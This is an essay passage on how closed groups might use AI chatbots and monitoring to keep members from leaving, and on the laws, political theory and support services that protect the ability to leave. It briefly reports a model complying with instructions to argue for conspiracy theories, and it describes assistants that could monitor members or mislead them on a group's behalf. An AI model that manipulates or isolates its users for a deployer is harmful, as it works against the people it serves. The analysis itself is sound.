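Commenters on the essay doubted that such isolation could last. One argued that nobody would sell a chatbot that prevents its user from ever talking to an honest one, so most people would eventually encounter an honest chatbot, through curiosity or by chance. If someone seemed to be in a bad situation, the honest chatbot could persuade her to keep in touch and gradually talk her out of her beliefs. The commenter was not very confident in this argument and said it depended on how thoroughly a group could legally block contact.

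Shlegeris replied that if people knew that one chatbot would make them lose their faith and another would not, many would choose the second, and some company would sell it to them. He also saw no structural difference between protecting a child from an honest chatbot and protecting her from one that tries to steal her money. He thought a parent could reasonably have an AI monitor the conversation in both cases. Preventing this might require a government to ban AI systems that conform to their users' beliefs, which he considered illiberal. He compared the situation to homeschooling, which the United States already allows.

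His reply is stronger for adults who choose their own filter than for children who have never used anything else. Even if a filter treats the two chatbots alike, the difference between them also matters to the person using them. A thief's chatbot has to keep its user from checking what it says, while an honest one can encourage her to check, which helps only if she can look elsewhere.

Both sides could be right, because a group can survive while many of its members leave. Suppose a member has a 5% chance each year of a private conversation with an outside chatbot, and one in ten such conversations leads her to leave. The group then loses 0.5% of its members a year. After 50 years, about 22% of the original members would have left, and about 90% of those who remained would have had at least one such conversation. If every couple had six children and 78% of the children stayed, each generation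 would still be more than twice as large as the last. At the same rate of departure, a congregation of ageless elders who had no children would eventually lose nearly all its members.

The assumption that one conversation in ten leads to an exit is only an illustration. Conversations with AI have weakened people's existing belief in conspiracy theories, but nobody has tested whether they can also weaken beliefs that hold a person's whole family together. A chatbot could also change a member's mind, and she might still stay because she has nowhere else to live.

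### Models that nobody can withdraw

The commenters also disagreed about whether AI companies' rules would allow a chatbot to keep believers away from other views. Such rules may not matter much to a determined group, because it could use an open-weight model. By late 2026 the best of these were only some months behind the best closed models. If a company refused to help leaders monitor or mislead their members, the leaders could probably find an open-weight model with similar abilities within a year, and retrain it if it refused too. The model's developer could not withdraw or update their downloaded copy.

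Leaders would then have to decide whether to keep the same model for decades. If they left its instructions alone, an unchanged model would keep teaching the same things. But its training data would not cover later events, so a filter from 2026 might not recognize an argument or a device from 2040.

If the leaders replaced the model every few years, they would need to fit each new one to their doctrine and check the result. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could use older, trusted copies of an AI to test newer ones for changes in values. A small group could try a simple version of this by having the old model question the new one about doctrine. The group would still need someone who understood the technology well enough to notice a failure, and that person would probably know more about the outside world than any other member.

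Open-weight models could also help members leave. North Koreans have watched foreign dramas on smuggled USB sticks, and a small model can fit on one too. A member with a device that could run it could ask about jobs, housing or the age of the Earth offline, and leaders who monitored only the network would not see her questions.

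## When should outsiders step in, and what protects the ability to leave?

Political theorists have argued for decades about how far a liberal society should interfere with closed groups that treat their own members harshly. Much of the argument is about whether members' freedom to leave is enough.

### Is the freedom to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks it is. His case, set out most fully in his 2003 book *The Liberal Archipelago*, rests on roughly four premises:

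1. People care deeply about living by their conscience, so nobody should force them to act against it.
2. The state has no special insight into how people should live. If it reforms a religious group, it imposes one disputed view on people who hold another.
3. A group has authority over its members because they go along with it, whether or not they ever chose to join.
4. Members who are free to leave but stay are going along with it.

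Kukathas argued that outsiders should leave a group alone as long as it lets people go. There has to be a society outside that will take them in, but leaving does not have to be easy. On this view, a woman who would lose her home and family by leaving is still free to leave. Kukathas accepted that his position would protect some groups that keep children out of school or refuse them ordinary medical care, but he was more afraid of a state with the power to correct such groups.

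The philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people a group harms most are often the least able to leave, and that many of them are women and girls. Girls in many traditional groups get less schooling than boys and marry young, often to someone their parents chose. They also grow up learning to obey, which can make another life hard to imagine. Members who can't credibly threaten to leave have little say in how the group treats them, as Hirschman's theory predicts. Even a woman who could leave may not want to, and Okin thought she should not have to choose between mistreatment and losing everyone she knows.

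Gloriavale fits Okin's argument, since far more boys than girls had left as teenagers. North Korea fits it less well, since most people who reach the South are women. This is partly because the state ties men more closely to the army and official workplaces. Who is least able to leave therefore depends on the organization. *Exit, freedom and gender* (Kukathas, 2013) also lists the role and status of the person who wants to leave among the factors that shape a right of exit.

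The fourth premise is the weakest. Someone who expects to go to hell if she leaves, or who knows nothing about life outside, may stay without accepting how the group treats her. AI monitoring would weaken the premise further if leaders used it to find doubters and frighten them into silence. Even on Kukathas's account, a group that uses cameras to catch people leaving and bring them back has no claim to be left alone. But his account gives outsiders little reason to object to a group that uses software only to identify doubters and argue with them.

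Okin's critics doubted that the state could solve the problem. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, a reply to an earlier essay by Okin, took her to want minorities to reform themselves before they received group rights, which he called impractical and counterproductive. He also described Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents, while many French feminists saw the headscarves only as subordination. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that both sides overlook the state's part in making women vulnerable within their groups. For example, a visa that depends on a woman's marriage gives her husband a threat he would not otherwise have.

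Outsiders can avoid part of this dispute if they protect people's ability to leave and don't try to reform what a group believes. That would not satisfy Okin, who also wanted to help women who stay, but it requires much less of the state.

### Children and consenting adults

Neither theory deals easily with children, who have not agreed to anything and cannot leave by themselves. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future", which adults violate if they close off choices she could have made as an adult. The US Supreme Court gave parents more power than Feinberg's view would in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which let Amish families take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had not considered what most of the children wanted.

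Many ordinary parents filter what their young children see online, so a ban on monitoring children would be unpopular and unwise. A narrower rule could let parents choose a child's lessons and filter her phone, but require that she learn enough to earn a living outside the group, receive her own identity papers at 18, and be able to call a doctor or helpline in private. Israel's rule against blocking welfare services on kosher phones had a similar aim, but the blocking reportedly continued.

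Adults who ask for monitoring are a different case. The man who credited an accountability app with his recovery had chosen to restrict himself, and forbidding the app would have overridden his judgement. His consent would have meant less if his church had required the app, as Gracepoint does for its volunteer staff. A useful test is whether he could remove the app immediately without facing anything worse than an awkward conversation with his ally.

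EU data protection law uses a similar test. Consent counts only if a person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it, and regulators doubt that employees usually can. But the law lets religious bodies process data about members and former members without their consent if the processing is part of their legitimate activities, they have safeguards, and they don't pass the data on. The law does not apply to purely household activities, so it may offer little protection to a woman whose husband reads her messages.

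### Comparing protections

The earlier rule for deciding whether to try to leave gives a rough way to compare protections. In its starting case, a member tries only if her risk of being caught is below 30%. If the organization catches 40% of members who try to leave, she stays unless outsiders change her risk, the penalty, the burden of trying or what she would gain.

| What outsiders do | What changes | She tries if the risk is below | Her risk | Does she try? |
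|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |
| Pay the cost of trying | 10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | No |
| Provide a home and work outside | Gain rises from 100 to 200 | 0.48 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Limit punishment | Penalty falls from 200 to 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Limit monitoring | Risk falls from 0.40 to 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a protection can fail because the obstacle it removes isn't the one that kept her there. They also show that outsiders who can't stop the monitoring may still be able to help her.

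### Limits on monitoring

The EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, but not from what someone writes. An employer therefore could not use facial expressions to infer which staff are unhappy, as *WELD* did, but it could have a chatbot look for unhappiness in their emails without breaking this particular rule. This gap is large because reading messages with AI now costs so little.

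It is also unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers an intention to resign. The ban mentions only emotions, but the Commission's non-binding guidelines extend it to intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes the question as unsettled and gives the example of software that detects an employee's intention to quit from her face on video calls.

The guidelines define a workplace broadly enough to include volunteers. A church might therefore break the law by scanning its volunteers' faces for emotion, but probably not by scanning its congregation's. Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as high-risk, which makes it legal but subject to extra duties.

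The same category includes much of the AI that employers use to manage workers. A flight-risk model that influenced promotions or dismissals would probably fall into it, so a person would have to oversee the model and the employer would have to tell workers about it. The EU postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

People who work through apps have stronger protection on paper. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, platforms may not use automated systems to:

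- process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations;
- collect data while she is not working or offering to work;
- predict whether she will organize or bargain collectively;
- infer her beliefs, migration status or trade union membership.

These rules apply to text as well as faces. They contain no mention of predicting who will quit, so a platform could presumably still use its records of the jobs people accept to do so. The directive also lets workers take their ratings with them when they leave, which could make switching platforms easier if rivals recognize them.

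Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that only four did so in time. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) found in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

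It is too early to know whether the directive works. It allows only a person to decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, which might prevent some mistakes. In a Texas survey cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. But the reports of 20-second reviews by Israeli analysts suggest that a human check can be a formality. Regulators can also act under older laws. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

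### Contracts, debts and passports

Some of the best evidence that a legal change helps people leave comes from restrictions on non-compete clauses. In 2008, Oregon stopped employers from enforcing these clauses against low-paid hourly workers. Lipsitz and Starr (2022) found that hourly workers' wages then rose by 2–3% on average, and that these workers changed jobs 12–18% more often. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban on most non-compete clauses in 2024, but a court blocked it before it took effect, and the Commission stopped defending it in 2025. Protection still depends on the state; California, for example, generally refuses to enforce the clauses.

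California also banned most training-repayment clauses in contracts signed from January 2026. EU law requires employers to provide any legally required training for free. Neither rule cancels a debt to a recruiter or moneylender in another country, and such a debt often keeps a migrant worker from leaving.

Many countries forbid employers to keep workers' passports, but a ban may have little effect. Qatar outlawed the practice in 2009, yet about 90% of the low-income migrants that Gardner and colleagues surveyed there a few years later said their employer held their passport. A worker who lives in her employer's dormitory takes a serious risk by complaining.

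Governments can also loosen migrant workers' ties to their employers. Since 2019, Canada has let migrants whose work permit names a single employer apply for an open permit if they face abuse, so they can report the employer without losing the right to work. They must provide evidence of the abuse. The United Arab Emirates' 2011 reform, which raised migrants' earnings, did not require workers to file a complaint.

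### Psychological pressure

The French Parliament's *LOI no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024) made it a crime to put or keep someone in a state of psychological or physical subjection. Prosecutors must prove that the accused used serious or repeated pressure, or techniques that can impair a person's judgement. They must also prove that this seriously damaged the victim's health or led the victim to do, or fail to do, something that seriously harmed them.

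The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison and a €375,000 fine. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the victim is a child or especially vulnerable, or if the offender leads a group that creates or exploits such subjection or uses digital means. If any two of these conditions apply, the maximum is seven years and €1 million, which would probably be the case for a leader of such a group who committed the offence through a chatbot.

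France already punished people who fraudulently exploited someone in this state. According to a committee debate in the Assemblée nationale, the new offence also covers putting someone in the state, even without fraudulent abuse. The Sénat committee had at first removed the offence from the bill. There seems to be no study yet of whether the law has helped anyone leave a group.

Coercive control has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers repeated behaviour, such as isolating someone, tracking her phone or controlling her money, that might look minor if each act were considered on its own. But it applies only between partners, former partners and relatives. A husband who monitors his wife on an elder's orders could commit the offence, but the elder generally could not be charged as the main offender unless related to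 her. The Family Survival Trust wants the law to cover groups too.

Coercive control is hard to prove, partly because much of it happens in private. Monitoring software could make it easier to prove by keeping a dated record of every report and reprimand, if police can get the records before leaders delete them.

### What an AI assistant may withhold

A group that builds its assistant on a commercial model has to follow the developer's rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to treat the organizations that deploy them and the people who use them. Both documents let an organization limit topics, give the assistant a persona and keep its instructions confidential. A church could therefore offer an assistant that explains only its own doctrine.

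Anthropic's constitution also allows an organization to restrict what Claude does for its users, but not to turn Claude against them. Whatever the organization's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through threats or false urgency. It also should not help collect their data illegally.

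OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who may override them. A section added in October 2025 tells the assistant to support people's ties to the wider world and not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence on itself. This section has the highest rank, so an organization can't override it. OpenAI also promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only in its own consumer products. It encourages, but doesn't require, businesses that build on its models to do the same.

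Suppose a member asks her group's assistant how to rent a room in the city. Under Anthropic's rules, the assistant may decline, but it should tell her that it can't help with that, not that no landlord would accept her. An honest refusal helps her only if she has someone else to ask.

These rules do not stop leaders from reading what she typed, because an organization that runs its own assistant can usually store every conversation, whatever the model replies. Published rules also do not guarantee how a model behaves. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, usually complied when Costello and colleagues told it to argue for conspiracy theories. A group that dislikes the rules can also use an open-weight model instead.

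### Housing, money and legal help

Several charities help people after they leave. Footsteps in New York and Hillel in Israel work with former ultra-Orthodox Jews, and a trust in New Zealand supports people from Gloriavale. Depending on the charity, they may offer emergency housing, tutoring, custody advice, or the company of others who have left. In the British survey by Dave and colleagues, far more former members said that relationships mattered most for recovery than said housing did, so a grant alone may not be enough.

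Nobody seems to have tested whether such help makes people more likely to leave or to stay out. The closest good evidence comes from women leaving violent partners. In a 1999 study, Sullivan and Bybee randomly assigned 278 women leaving an American shelter either to work with an advocate for ten weeks or to receive no extra help. The advocates helped them find housing, work, legal advice and whatever else they needed. Over the next two years, more than twice as many women with an advocate experienced no further violence as women without one. A woman who leaves a closed group may also lose her home and income at once, but she may lose every relative who could have taken her in as well.

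Legal help matters most when children are involved. A parent may stay because she expects a court to leave the children with the group, especially if judges treat familiar schools and customs as a reason not to move them. A lawyer can tell her before she leaves what the court is likely to consider, but can't promise her custody.

People who leave a closed state need another state to accept them. A UN treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, gives everyone the right to leave any country, and North Korea is a party to it. China has joined the Refugee Convention but calls escaped North Koreans illegal economic migrants and sends many back. Some governments have been more helpful to exiles, such as Lithuania and Poland, which have issued travel documents to Belarusians who can't safely renew their passports.

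### Religious liberty

Laws meant to protect members can be used to suppress unpopular faiths. In 2004 a Moscow court dissolved the city's Jehovah's Witnesses community, partly on the grounds that it broke up families. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2010 that the evidence did not support that claim. Russia banned the whole organization as extremist in 2017 and has since imprisoned many believers.

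Politicians can also use such laws against one another. *La France Insoumise est-elle une "secte" ?* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 two French opposition deputies asked Miviludes, the government body that monitors cult-like abuses, to examine the methods and leadership of a left-wing party. Such a request can damage a party by associating it with the word "sect", even if no prosecution or other action follows.

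A law against confiscating passports carries less of this risk, because a court can establish who held the passport without judging anyone's beliefs. Under a law against subjection, the court must decide whether a believer's judgement was impaired, and a hostile court might treat the belief itself as proof. The French law reduces this risk by applying only where there is also serious harm.

Shunning is harder to regulate by law. A Belgian court fined the Jehovah's Witnesses €96,000 in 2021 over their treatment of former members, but an appeals court overturned the ruling the next year. In Barry's terms, the loss from being shunned is mostly associative, so the state could more easily object to software that leaders use to enforce shunning than to the shunning itself.

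### Parental rights

Removing children from a group protects them only if the danger is worse than the removal. In 2008 Texas took more than 400 children from a ranch belonging to a polygamous Mormon sect. The state's supreme court sent them back because officials had not shown that all of them were in immediate danger. Yet some girls had been abused, and a jury later convicted the sect's leader of sexually assaulting two of them.

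In 2013, German police removed about 40 children from the Twelve Tribes, a Christian group, after a journalist secretly filmed adults beating children with canes. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the German courts' decisions in 2018. The evidence concerned specific acts of violence. A parent who gives her child a filtered phone and an AI tutor has done nothing comparable, even if the child grows up knowing little about other ways to live. Inspecting the child's education would be more proportionate than removing the child from the home.

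### Enforceability

Governments are often slow to put protections in place. In September 2026 the European Commission opened cases against countries that had missed deadlines for several sets of rules, including some against human trafficking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The EU's court can fine countries that delay, but the process can take years.

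A court victory may not stop a determined leader either. Three Canadians won $56 million for defamation from Liana Shanti, an online spiritual teacher in Hawaii and alleged cult leader, but she kept posting about them after the ruling (Miller and Haines, 2026, *Une présumée cheffe de secte continue de s’en prendre à des Canadiens*). Groups can also move abroad. After the German raid, many members of the Twelve Tribes settled in the Czech Republic.

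Inspectors would struggle to find an AI system that runs offline on a group's own computer. Bans on monitoring are therefore easier to enforce against an employer or app company, which has records, customers and assets to lose, than against a commune. For a commune, outsiders may do better to focus on helping people after they leave, such as by making sure that someone without papers can get a bed, a bank account and a lawyer.

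Members can use outside help only if they know it exists, and leaders who control their phones can keep them from finding out. Teachers, doctors and labour inspectors who see members alone can tell them in person. But members who have grown up hearing that outsiders are wicked will find it difficult to believe what they say.
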